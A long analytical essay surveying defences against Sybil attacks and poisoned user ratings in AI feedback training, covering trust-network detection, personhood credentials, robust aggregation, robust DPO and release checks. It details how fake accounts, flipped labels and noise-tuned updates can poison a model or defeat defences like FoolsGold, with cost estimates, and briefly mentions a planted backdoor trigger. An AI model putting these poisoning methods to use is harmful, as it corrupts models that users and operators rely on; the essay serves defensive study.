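In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur considered whether the participants in a network could work out for themselves which identities are separate. The paper assumes that they know one another only through messages and that no authority vouches for anyone. Its other assumptions favor the defenders, since every message from an honest participant arrives and secure encryption is available. Under these conditions, two identities can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one computer could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit.

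Douceur proved four results about such tests:

- An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest computer that the system has to admit can pass as 1,000 participants.
- If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each one and pass as any number of participants.
- If members admit anyone for whom q existing members vouch, q dishonest members can admit as many false identities as they like.
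- If honest members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can collect a separate set of q vouchers for each false identity. With a million honest members and q set at 100, that makes 10,000 identities.

A large system that relies on resource tests and vouching could prevent Sybil attacks only if everyone had nearly equal resources, all the tests happened at once, and each new identity needed more members to vouch for it than there were dishonest or faulty members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic.

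An AI company is in a better position because, as a central authority, it decides who gets an account. But it still has to determine whether two applicants are the same person, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for this. According to the survey, doing so in practice requires a manual or in-person check, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

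A company might instead give more weight to accounts that other accounts trust. Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 that this fails for a large class of reputation rules. As Traupman summarises their result, any system is open to Sybil attacks if its scores depend only on the pattern of connections and would not change if the accounts were renamed. An attacker can copy the honest network using fake accounts that praise one another in the same pattern. The highest-rated fake account must then get the same score as the highest-rated honest one.

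A reputation system can resist fake accounts by measuring reputation from an account that the operator already trusts. One such rule treats each account's trust in another as a pipe, with more trust making a wider pipe. An account's score is the largest flow that can reach it from the trusted account. If fake accounts connect to honest ones only through their owner's account, any flow that reaches them must first pass through that account, so none of them can score higher than it does.

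*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is not enough. The rule calculates each score separately, so every fake account can receive the full flow. If the owner has a score of 5, each of 100 fake accounts can also have a score of 5, for a total of 500. An operator that weighted ratings by reputation would then give the attacker 100 times as much influence. Preventing this requires a rule that makes the fake accounts share a fixed amount of trust.

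### Trust networks

Trust-network defences limit fake accounts as a group. They start from a map of which account holders know and trust one another. Yu's *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (2011) calls a link between an honest account and a fake one an attack edge. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and link them to each other, but each attack edge requires an honest person's trust. The fake accounts therefore form a region of the map with few links to the rest.

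To find that region, the defence uses random walks. A walk starts at a trusted account, moves to one of its contacts at random, then to one of that account's contacts, and so on. If honest people form a well-connected network, a walk of only 10 or 20 steps ends almost anywhere in it. But so short a walk seldom happens upon one of the few links that lead to the fake accounts. For a walk of w steps from a randomly chosen honest account, in a network with n honest accounts and g attack edges,

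$$\Pr(\text{the walk crosses an attack edge}) \le \frac{g\,w}{n}.$$

With a million honest accounts, 1,000 attack edges and walks of 20 steps, the probability is at most 2%. It doesn't depend on how many fake accounts there are.

In the simplest version of the defence, a trusted account sends out about a million walks and accepts every account where a walk ends. At most about 20,000 walks would cross into the fake region, so the trusted account would accept no more than that many fake accounts, or about 20 per attack edge, even if the attacker had created a billion.

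*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) made this practical for checking one account at a time. The checking account and the account being checked each send out many short walks and record the last link of every walk. The checking account accepts the other if their lists have a link in common. In a network with 10 million links, two honest accounts that each record 10,000 of them should have about ten in common. The checking account also limits how many others it accepts because of any one link, so a few walks that stray into the fake region can't get every account there accepted.

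The number of fake accounts that SybilLimit accepts per attack edge grows only with the logarithm of the number of honest users. In a simulated network of a million people, it accepted about ten per edge, compared with nearly 2,000 for the researchers' earlier system. An attacker would therefore need almost 100,000 real trust relationships before the accepted fake accounts outnumbered the honest ones. No method of this kind can reduce the number to zero, because a handful of fake accounts per edge changes the network's shape too little to detect.

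These guarantees suit systems that are safe as long as honest members are in the majority, but someone who wants to change a chatbot's answer to one obscure question doesn't need a majority of all accounts. At ten accounts per edge, an attacker with 30 trusting acquaintances could get 300 Sybil accounts accepted. SybilLimit also accepted only about 95% of honest accounts in tests on real networks. Yu considers such errors tolerable for sharing storage space, but at that rate an operator with 100 million honest users would ignore five million of them.

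A related system, SybilRank, ranks accounts by how likely short random walks from trusted accounts are to reach them, adjusted for how many friends each account has. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes its use at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most likely to be fake deserved suspension. When Tuenti's staff inspected accounts that users had reported, only about 5% were fake. The 90% figure does not measure how many fake accounts SybilRank missed because it ranked them as more trustworthy.

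### Fake accounts with real friends

Trust-network defenses assume that fake accounts have few honest friends. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, tested that assumption on Renren, a Chinese social network, using the company's records of which accounts were fake. They found that most of the fake accounts' links were to ordinary users, and that the fake accounts didn't form a separate region of the network.

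This makes the SybilLimit guarantee useless for such a network, because a limit of ten fake accounts per attack edge has no effect if every fake account has its own edge. This does not disprove the mathematics, because Yu's version requires links between people who know each other offline and have confirmed it by exchanging a secret key. Accepting a friend request from a stranger is much weaker evidence of trust.

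Later systems tried to make use of online friendships anyway. *Íntegro* (2015) allows for attackers befriending many real users. It predicts which users are likely to accept such requests and gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro's precision was up to ten times that of SybilRank in a trial at Tuenti. That comparison must concern a harder set of accounts than the 200,000 above, where SybilRank's precision was already 90%, because precision cannot exceed 100%.

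*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook system that detects fake new accounts by looking at whom they try to befriend and how those people respond. It could identify fakes after only a few friend requests. Much like the methods that compare accounts' activity, it uses the network as evidence about behaviour, and it does not guarantee a maximum number of fakes.

Most AI assistants have no network of friends to examine. An operator could record who invited whom, but Yu, Gibbons and colleagues note that an honest person may also introduce many others. Asking customers to list the people they trust would mean collecting sensitive information that a chatbot doesn't otherwise need. The method fits best where an assistant is part of a social network or workplace system that already records its users' connections.

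### What verification does to the price of an account

Most services only ask new users for something that is tedious to obtain many times. This makes each additional account harder to create, but it doesn't prove that each account belongs to a different person.

In 2011, Yu found that solving 1,000 picture puzzles meant to be solvable only by humans cost a few dollars. Codes sent by text message cost attackers more, though often not much more. The University of Cambridge's Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of getting a fake account through this check. Over the year to July 2025, the average was about $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan.

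At those prices, the cost of an attack depends on how many accounts it needs. Raising a model from fifth place to first on Chatbot Arena would take 20,600 accounts at ten interactions each, costing about $5,400 at the American price and $102,000 at the Japanese one. But 100 accounts giving two ratings each could supply the 200 ratings in the standard *LLM Hypnosis* experiment, and they would cost $26 at the American price. If an operator applied the same phone check everywhere, an attacker could also choose the cheapest country, unless the operator compared where accounts were registered with where they were used.

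Requiring payment makes fake accounts even more expensive. If an operator trained only on ratings from customers who had paid $20 a month for three months, 100 accounts would cost $6,000 in subscriptions, and the attacker would need enough payment cards to keep the operator from linking the accounts. But the operator would stop learning from people who use the free version, who may want different things from a chatbot.

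An operator can use login history to ignore ratings from accounts that are less than 90 days old or not used regularly, so an attacker must plan months ahead and keep every account active in the meantime. This is a poor defence against hijacked accounts, which already have a history. It also gives long-standing accounts a resale value, because a buyer can skip the wait.

Each of these checks excludes some honest people. Not everyone has their own phone number or bank card, and a limit of one account per internet address would shut out people who share an address through a household, office or mobile network. Checks strict enough to stop a determined attacker tend to exclude more honest people.

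### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a distinct human being, ideally without showing which one. It is meant to make a person's second account much harder to get than their first. Phone verification doesn't do this, because a person's fiftieth phone number costs the same as their first.

In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues say that an issuer must give each person at most one credential, and that people must be able to use it under a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody should be able to link those pseudonyms to each other or to the person, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

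The two requirements seem to conflict, since a service has to recognise a returning person without knowing who it is. Cryptography makes this possible, in roughly these steps:

1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before.
2. The applicant's phone generates a secret number s, and the issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a public list.
3. When the person registers with a service, the phone calculates a pseudonym, H(s, service name), where H is a scrambling function that nobody can feasibly reverse.
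4. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that the pseudonym comes from a secret on the list but reveals nothing about which one.

A person always gets the same pseudonym at a given service, so the service can refuse a second account. Their pseudonym is different at another service because the formula includes the service's name. The issuer never learns s, so it can't work out anyone's pseudonym.

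World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, uses a device called the Orb to photograph a person's irises. The system converts the images into a code and compares it with those of everyone who has enrolled. World ID expanded in 2026. Human Passport lets users gather several weaker credentials that together suggest a unique person. In Idena, participants worldwide solve puzzles during the same two-minute window, so that one person has time for only one account. Other projects have people meet in person at the same hour, since nobody can be in two places at once. The puzzle sessions and the meetings are both practical versions of Douceur's condition that all the tests happen together, but puzzles work only while software is worse at them than people are.

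Checking that someone has not already enrolled gets harder as a system grows. If the scans of two different people match by mistake with probability f, and N people have enrolled, the system wrongly rejects a newcomer with a probability of about Nf. To keep this probability below 1% with 100 million people enrolled, f has to be below one in ten billion. Researchers doubt that faces differ enough for this, which is an argument for using irises and for letting people appeal.

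### Objections to personhood credentials

Critics worry most about exclusion. People may lack identity documents, live far from a scanning device, or refuse to have their eyes photographed. Supporters can reply that an AI company could let anyone use the chatbot and require a credential only for ratings that affect training. That restriction is much milder, but the model would learn less from the people least likely to have credentials.

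The privacy objection applies more to enrolling for a credential than to using it. Zero-knowledge proofs protect people's privacy when they show a credential, but to get one they have to trust the issuer's device to scan a body part they can't change. Some systems reduce the damage from a leak by keeping the original images on the user's phone or working only with encrypted data. World has also rewarded people with cryptocurrency for enrolling, and in January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority ordered it to stop the rewards because payment could compromise free consent. Even a perfectly private credential would not guarantee anonymity to a chatbot's users, because they may reveal who they are in conversation.

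Issuers would also have considerable power. A dishonest one could invent people and give their credentials to an ally, or refuse to enrol someone it disliked. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one. This would loosen the limit on accounts, because someone who enrols with five issuers could open five accounts at a service that accepts them all. For most purposes, five accounts per person would still be much better than 300.

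The hardest problem for AI feedback is that people can rent out or sell their credentials. An issuer can make credentials expire, and a service can periodically ask for a new scan, which makes a purchased credential less useful. Neither measure prevents someone from lending a credential for the few seconds it takes to rate an answer. Privacy protections also make enforcement harder, because a service that catches a rented credential can ban the pseudonym but can't warn other services about the person behind it. Still, an attacker would have to find a willing person for every account, and any of them might reveal the scheme.

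A personhood credential also does not stop paid raters or volunteers who use one account each. If 300 forum members agreed to approve a false answer, each using a single account with a valid credential, they would outvote 40 honest users who rated it.

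## Limiting what any group of accounts can change

An operator can also limit the damage from dishonest ratings without identifying who gave them. One way is robust aggregation, which combines inputs so that a limited share of bad ones can change the result only a little. This suspends nobody, so it doesn't wrongly accuse honest users. But every such rule assumes some limit on the attacker, and the protection ends when the attacker exceeds it.

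### Caps on each account

The simplest rule is to cap how many ratings from one account can enter the training data. For spam filters, Bursztein recommends either a cap or weights that shrink as a user reports more examples, so that a few users or IP addresses can't supply a large fraction of the data.

Suppose an account's first rating counts in full, its second counts for half, its third for a third, and so on. An attacker who gives 300 upvotes from one account then has the influence of only 6.3 full upvotes. But 300 accounts that give one upvote each still have the influence of 300, and even a strict cap of one rating per account would not reduce that. A cap limits a group's influence to the cap times the number of accounts, so its protection depends on how well the system limits the number of accounts. At the American price of $0.26 for a phone-verified account, 300 accounts would cost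 $78.

The operator can also cap the number of ratings it counts from each internet address. If the 300 accounts used ten addresses and the cap were five, at most 50 of their ratings would count. But the cap would also discard honest ratings from people who share an address, and an attacker can rent more addresses.

Capping each account's ratings of a single subject does less harm to honest users than capping its total ratings. It limits someone who approves the same claim a hundred times without reducing the influence of someone who rates a hundred different answers.

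### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the smallest share of bad inputs that lets an attacker push the result to any value. The scores 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 have a mean of 5.4 and a median, or middle value, of 5. If an attacker replaces the 7 with 7,000, the mean jumps to 1,404 but the median is still 5. A single bad value can move a mean anywhere, so the mean's breakdown point is close to zero in a large dataset. An attacker who controls two of the five scores can shift the median, but only within the range of the honest scores. An attacker who controls three can set it to anything. The median's breakdown point is therefore about one half, the highest possible for a rule that treats all inputs alike.

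Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are less exposed to extreme values because each vote can take only one of two values. The mean is the approval rate, which moves a little with each false vote. The median is the majority rating, which stays the same until the attacker has enough votes to change the majority, and then flips.

The breakdown point applies to each target separately. If 40 honest users rated an answer and all of them approved, 41 disapproving accounts are a majority, however many other users the chatbot has. If it has a million users, those 41 accounts are about 0.004% of the total. Disagreement among honest users makes the attack easier. If 30 of the 40 approved and ten disapproved, 21 false votes would be enough.

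In *DSybil* (2009), Yu, Shi and colleagues worked out the consequences for recommendation systems, where perhaps 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on a typical item. An attacker with 100,000 infected computers and one account on each could outvote them unless the system had 10 to 100 million honest users. Trust networks don't solve the problem, because at best they limit Sybil accounts to about one per attack edge. If each user has ten contacts, an attacker who takes over 0.1% of honest accounts gets enough attack edges to have as many Sybil accounts as there are honest voters on an item where 1% vote.

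### Krum, the median and FoolsGold

Much of the research on robust aggregation concerns federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each participant trains a copy on its own records and sends back an update, a long list of numbers that describes how the model should change. A central server combines the updates. A Sybil attacker tries to join under many identities at once.

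Krum, a rule designed for this setting, selects the update with the closest neighbours. It assumes that at most f of the n updates are bad, adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and keeps the update with the smallest total. With 15 participants, of whom five may be dishonest, each total covers eight neighbours. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value across all participants for each number in the update. Both rules require a majority of honest participants.

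FoolsGold instead gives little weight to participants whose past updates closely match someone else's, because Sybils that share one aim should send updates that are more alike than those of honest participants. It compares participants' accumulated updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) compared these rules in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which together trained a small model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Between two and 15 Sybil hospitals also took part from the tenth of 50 training rounds. The table gives the probability that the final model ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5, and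 the models scored about 0.87 to 0.89 without an attack.

| What the Sybils sent | Sybil share | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical random numbers | 50% | 0.500 | below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| The same, with a little noise (σ = 0.1) | 50% | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| The same, with more noise (σ = 0.3) | 50% | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| The same, with a lot of noise (σ = 1) | 50% | 0.792 | 0.897 | failed |
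| Updates trained on reversed labels | 33% | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| Updates trained on reversed labels | 50% | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.892 |

The median and Krum worked well while Sybils were a minority, but both failed when identical Sybils made up 50% or 60% of participants. FoolsGold kept its score of 0.888 at 60%.

Independent noise reversed that result once there was enough of it. If each Sybil adds its own noise of relative size σ to a shared list, the expected similarity between two Sybils is about

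$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The similarity between Sybils is still 0.92 when σ is 0.3 but only 0.5 when σ is 1. When σ was 1, the Sybils resembled one another less than the honest hospitals did, since honest hospitals learn similar things from similar patients. FoolsGold therefore reduced the honest hospitals' weight. Just five Sybils, a third of all participants, held all the weight by round 26, and the model's score fell to 0.464.

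No single amount of noise defeated all three rules, so an attacker would benefit from knowing which one the server used. The tests otherwise favoured the defence, because Tertulino and colleagues gave Krum the true number of Sybils, capped at the maximum it can handle, and tried no attack optimised against a particular rule. All the records came from a single hospital system, so real hospitals might differ more from one another.

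The best protection combined scarce identities with robust aggregation. When the server accepted only hospitals with a credential from a trusted authority and then took the median, the score stayed at 0.893 despite 15 Sybils. Credentials alone did not protect against attacks by genuine hospitals. When the two largest reversed their own labels, the score fell to a mean of 0.411 under ordinary averaging but was again 0.893 with the median.

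### From hospitals to ratings

These rules don't transfer easily to a chatbot, because hospitals in a federation all work on the same question while chatbot users rate answers on many different subjects. Suppose one of the model's weights affects only answers about a small company. Out of a million accounts, 40 have rated such answers, and the other 999,960 don't push that weight in either direction, so the coordinate-wise median is zero. Using the median would block 200 false ratings, but it would also block the 40 honest ones, and the model would never learn anything that most users don't rate. Weights in a real model affect many subjects at once, so the effect would be less clear-cut. Krum would be even less suitable, because it would update the model using only one account's ratings.

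An operator could instead group ratings by subject and take the majority verdict in each group. This preserves honest ratings on rare subjects, but 41 accounts can again outvote 40.

FoolsGold has the same difficulties as other methods that compare accounts. Many chatbot users rate too few answers to compare, and it may penalize honest people who rate alike because they have similar interests. Bridging rules, which reward approval from people who usually disagree, also discount agreement among similar users. An attacker can imitate the noise in the hospital experiment by giving each account some unrelated ratings.

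The operator of a chatbot has two advantages over the hospitals' server. Users can send only prompts and ratings, not arbitrary lists of numbers, so the operator can limit how far each prompt or rating moves the model. The operator also sees the ratings themselves and can check what they reward.

An AI company may also be able to use FLTrust, a method that scores each update against a small, clean dataset that the server holds. Tertulino and colleagues note that FLTrust can withstand a dishonest majority but suits hospitals badly, because they joined the federation to avoid handing over such data. The company can create the dataset by paying people it trusts to rate a sample of answers. The sample would protect only the subjects it covered, so an attacker could choose a question the company hadn't thought of.

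### Influence that accounts have to earn

Instead of treating all accounts alike, an operator can give a new account very little influence and let it earn more by being right. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), describe an algorithm of this kind that they had introduced in 2007, the influence limiter. It works on a system that predicts whether a user will like an item:

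1. When someone rates the item, the system records how far that rating moved the prediction.
2. When the user later gives their own verdict, the rater gains credit if the move made the prediction more accurate and loses credit if it made it less accurate.
3. The system shrinks the rater's next move so that it can't do more harm than the rater's credit plus a small starting allowance, c/n.

Each account can therefore do at most c/n net damage, and n accounts together can do at most c. This bound holds whatever share of the raters is honest. An account that repeats earlier ratings earns little credit, because those ratings have already moved the prediction.

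Suppose, for example, that every prediction starts at 50%, the system measures error by the squared gap between prediction and verdict, and c/n is 0.001. A new account can move its first prediction only to about 50.1%. If the user likes the item, the account's allowance roughly doubles, and it doubles again after the next correct rating. After about ten correct ratings in a row, the account can move a prediction to nearly 90%. Preparing for a million Sybil accounts instead of a thousand would add only about ten ratings to this trial period.

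During the trial period, the system mostly ignores honest newcomers too. In 2008 Resnick and Sami proved that some of this loss is unavoidable. Any system that limits the damage from n false accounts to c must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each genuine rater that grows with the logarithm of n/c. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. Among 1,000 accounts that guess, about one will be right ten times in a row, so ten correct ratings are weak evidence that a rater is informed. Among a million, about one will be right 20 times in a row. If the number of Sybil accounts has no limit, no run of correct ratings is long enough to rule out guessing, and a fully robust system would have to ignore everyone.

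DSybil applies a similar idea to sites where each item is either good or bad, such as the news site Digg. A user's copy of the system comes to trust people who voted for items that the user later found good. It stops adding trust when the voters it already trusts give enough help, which keeps Sybil accounts from collecting trust by voting for items that are obviously good. Yu and colleagues prove that the expected number of bad recommendations a user follows is at most of the order of

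$$D \log M$$

where M is the largest number of Sybil accounts that vote on any one item. D is the smallest number of honest users who between them voted for a large share of the good items, such as 60%. Because of the logarithm, going from ten Sybil voters to ten billion multiplies the bound by only ten. In an experiment on a year of Digg data, about 12% of recommendations were bad even with ten billion Sybil votes on an item and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The rate was about 4% for people who had used DSybil for a month before the attack began.

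This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because DSybil's losses still grow with the number of Sybils. The system also has to limit M, so once an item has too many votes, every voter must solve a one-minute computer puzzle each week. Casting ten billion votes would then take about a million machines.

Both systems depend on a later verdict from someone trustworthy, which is hard to get for a chatbot. DSybil can rely on each user's own judgement because it recommends stories to each user separately, and a user may read 20 a day. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a later protocol that also protects several groups with incompatible tastes at once. A chatbot's users share one model, so the operator needs verdicts that are valid for all of them. If honest users accept code that lacks a security check, accounts that promote such code will earn credit.

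The influence limiter's bound also limits only the net damage across all items, not the damage to any single one. An attacker could earn credit by rating recipes accurately and use it all on one false claim about a company. Keeping separate credit for each subject would prevent this, but few users rate any subject often enough to earn much. The bound counts only the immediate change in a prediction, not the effect on later predictions, which is the purpose of an attack on a model's training.

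### Preference tuning with false labels

Another approach changes the training method so that false preferences affect the model less. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) developed defences for DPO, which trains a model directly on pairwise preferences. They build on their earlier result that, in a simple model, reversing a preference shifts training by a fixed amount that depends only on how much the two answers differ. A defender can therefore calculate the largest effect each comparison could have if someone had flipped it, without knowing whether anyone has.

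Their basic method, trimming, removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect, where K is the most flips the defender expects. If there are N comparisons and δ is the largest possible effect among those that remain, K flips can change the average push by at most

$$\frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}.$$

The defender also loses whatever the model would have learned from the discarded comparisons. A variant of the method adds a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

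Yang and colleagues tested these methods on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts, with 30% of the labels flipped. They call this a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. The table shows how far each model's preferences among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Flips aimed at a chosen model |
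|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty for moving far | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The correction for random errors assumes that each label is wrong independently with a known probability. It was the best method when that was true, but by far the worst against the targeted attack. Both it and trimming alone did worse against that attack than no defence. Trimming removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, along with many honest ones.

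Trimming with a penalty reduced the damage from the targeted attack by more than half. An existing method designed for changes in the user population did slightly better, at 0.103. Both have the drawback of changing the model even when nobody is attacking. On clean data, the penalty alone moved the model by 0.069, and the existing method moved it by 0.096.

Against smaller attacks, a penalty can do more harm than good. When the researchers flipped 5% of the labels in smaller samples from three datasets, every version with a penalty was further from the honest model than ordinary DPO was. The attacks that matter most for chatbots may be smaller still. In one experiment by Hillel and colleagues, poisoned ratings made up about 1% of the data. The measure in the table is also an average over many prompts, so a change to one answer would barely affect it. The guarantees apply only to simple models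 that describe each answer by a fixed list of features.

A defence for systems that keep collecting preferences as they learn has even stricter conditions. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues ask for many comparisons of each item and assume that the attacker can flip at most C of them. Their algorithm raises its estimate of an item's quality by an amount that depends on C, so that false votes against a good item don't stop the system from trying it. They point out that no algorithm can work if the attacker can flip an unlimited number of comparisons.

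They tested the algorithm on a simulated agent moving around an 11-by-11 grid. Under attack, it chose the best action 97.72% of the time, as often as an ordinary algorithm did without an attack. But with that simulation's settings, their theorem requires more than 1.6 million comparisons of an item for every one that the attacker flips. The true requirement may be much lower, but the theorem gives no guarantee to an operator who has 40 honest ratings of an answer.

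### Checks before release

Even if false ratings affect training, the operator can catch the result before users see it. Holding back a new version gives the operator time to look for suspicious accounts and remove their ratings. A long delay is awkward for systems like Cursor's Tab, whose training method needs recent data from the version it is updating.

Bursztein recommends comparing the new version with the old one on the same traffic. In a dark launch, the operator sends real requests to both versions but shows users only the old version's output. The operator can also replay past requests through both. Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset", a fixed set of normal examples and known attacks that the new version must handle correctly before release. The dataset protects against poisoning only if user feedback cannot change its correct answers.

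These checks are good at finding broad damage, such as a spam filter that suddenly lets through far more mail, but much worse at finding a narrow change. If users ask the attacker's target question once in a million prompts, a comparison on 100,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including it. The operator would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance, and would then have to notice one false answer among many harmless differences in wording. A fixed test of 10,000 questions has a similar weakness, because one wrong answer lowers the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

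An operator could improve the odds by choosing test questions based on the feedback. The attacker's accounts have to leave ratings, so the operator can look for subjects with unusually many approvals and ask both versions of the model about them. Someone then has to establish which answer is right, which takes research if the question is about an obscure company's earnings.

Comparing each release only with the previous one can miss slow changes. Suppose an attack makes a false answer half a percentage point more common in each release. No single comparison would look alarming, but with a release every five hours the total would reach 50 points in three weeks. Comparing each new version with one from several months ago would make the change visible, along with everything the model had legitimately learned since then.

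An operator that discovers an attack after release can roll back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after a ChatGPT update made the model too flattering. A rollback also undoes what the model learned from honest users. Unless the operator removes the false ratings from its data, the next training run may teach the model the same behavior again. The operator therefore needs a record of which ratings went into each version.

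Some narrow changes would probably pass all these tests. A coding assistant that leaves out a security check still writes programs that run, so tests of whether its code works would not reveal the problem. If a chatbot starts recommending one supplier over an equally good rival, no fixed answer key can be used to mark the recommendation wrong. A backdoor like the one Sanderson and colleagues planted is even harder to find, because ordinary traffic and fixed tests are unlikely to contain the trigger phrase.

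## Telling coordinated manipulation from genuine popular preference

Most defences against Sybil attacks treat unusual agreement as a sign of manipulation. But people also agree because they want the same thing, and sometimes they organise to ask for it. An operator that discards every sudden surge of similar ratings will lose some of its customers' strongest complaints.

### Why ratings alone can't settle the question

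If Sybil accounts give exactly the ratings that honest people could have given, no analysis of those ratings can expose them. The argument has four premises:

1. The operator's rule uses only the ratings.
2. Some honest population could have produced a certain pattern of ratings.
3. An attacker can add false ratings to the real ones so that the total has that same pattern.
4. A rule that receives the same pattern gives the same verdict, or the same odds of each verdict if it involves chance.

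The rule must therefore flag the honest population as often as it flags the attack, so the operator needs information from outside the ratings to tell the two apart.

The imitation doesn't have to be perfect. For any rule,

$$\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{attack}) - \Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{honest}) \le \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two patterns are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.1, a rule that wrongly flags 1% of honest populations can catch at most 11% of attacks.

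It is hard for an attacker to imitate honest ratings closely when the operator knows what they look like. In the earlier example, 1,000 honest people rate a claim and 34% approve. If the operator knows to expect 34%, an attacker can add only about 23 upvotes before the surplus exceeds one standard deviation, which would raise approval to 35.5%. If honest approval also varies by four percentage points from one claim to another, the attacker can add about 69 upvotes before reaching that threshold.

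The attacker's 300 upvotes stood out by 11.6 standard deviations in that example only because the operator had a baseline to compare them with. Without one, 640 approvals in 1,300 ratings look like the ratings of an ordinary claim that 49% of people like. An attacker can therefore add few votes undetected on a question with a long, stable record, but many more on a new product or a breaking news story.

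Honest users are also harder to imitate over a longer record, because an attacker can't see a chatbot company's logs to learn what honest histories look like. Some patterns have no plausible honest explanation, such as 300 seemingly unrelated accounts that all log in from one machine.

Operators can also use evidence besides ratings, such as payment records, login data and checks on whether an answer is true. The argument still applies to this larger record, but the attacker has to imitate all of it. The most useful additions are therefore those that honest users can supply easily and attackers can't, such as a proof-of-personhood credential, at least against attackers who don't pay real people.

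### Learning when most of the data is false

An operator can still learn something when false ratings outnumber honest ones. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies datasets in which only a share α is honest and an attacker may have chosen the rest. When α is one half, the false data can be a shifted copy of the honest data, and no method can tell which copy is real. But a method can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth.

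Suppose a navigation assistant asks 1,000 drivers how long a road takes to drive, and only 250 answer honestly. Their answers cluster around 20 minutes. An attacker controls the other 750 answers and could create equally convincing clusters around 35, 50 and 65 minutes. The assistant can't tell which cluster came from the honest drivers, but it can narrow the possibilities to four. A single timed drive of 21 minutes would then identify the 20-minute cluster as the right one.

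This works because false data close to the honest data can't distort the answer much, and false data far from it forms a separate cluster. When estimating an average, the error is roughly proportional to σ/√α, where σ measures how spread out the honest data is and α is the honest share of the data. The list is therefore less precise when honest answers vary widely or the honest share is very small.

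Charikar and colleagues also show that a small amount of verified data is enough to choose from the list, because the number of verified points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple sorting task in which most crowd workers are adversarial and the rest make occasional mistakes. But according to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier methods produced only rough candidates, so even a correct choice among them could leave a large error.

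These results help less with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the only question is whether an answer is good or bad, the short list is "good" and "bad", which the operator knew before collecting any ratings. The operator then has to rely entirely on the verified data to choose between them.

The verified data must also come from the same source as the honest data. For a factual question, the operator can check the facts. For a question of taste, it needs the opinions of people it knows are genuine users. If it used its employees' opinions instead, it would pick whichever answer they preferred.

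### What "authentic" can mean

Calling feedback authentic can mean three things: that each account belongs to a different person, that those people acted independently, and that their ratings express what they think. Feedback can be authentic in one sense and not in another, as these cases show.

| Case | Distinct people? | Independent? | Sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans organise to ask for a feature | Yes | No | Usually |
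| A company pays real people to rate | Yes | No | Usually not |
| A news event changes opinion overnight | Yes | Mostly, though all react to the same event | Yes |
| One person uses a thousand accounts to support a popular view | No | No | That one person may be |

Whether independence matters depends on what the operator wants to learn. If the ratings are evidence about a fact, people who copy one another add little. When n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they are as informative as

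$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 fans are worth about ten. But if the operator wants to know what people would like, each of the 300 still wants the feature, even if they all heard about it from the same forum post. The problem is that they may be unrepresentative, because users who don't want the feature had no reason to organise.

Paid raters pose a different problem because a few might honestly like the product. The operator would need evidence of the payment, such as an advertisement recruiting raters, or a way to learn what the same people say when they aren't paid.

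Honest ratings after a news event can closely resemble an attack. If a chatbot recommends an airline that has just cancelled thousands of flights, many users may give the recommendation a thumbs down within an hour. The operator can look for a public event that explains the surge, but an attacker can wait for such an event and hide false ratings among the honest ones.

The person with a thousand accounts can do harm even when most people agree with them. Suppose 600 of 1,000 honest users prefer shorter answers. Adding the thousand accounts would raise the apparent majority from 60% to 80%, and an operator might then shorten answers for everyone instead of offering a choice. The accounts would also build a history of agreeing with the majority, which could give them more influence in a later attack.

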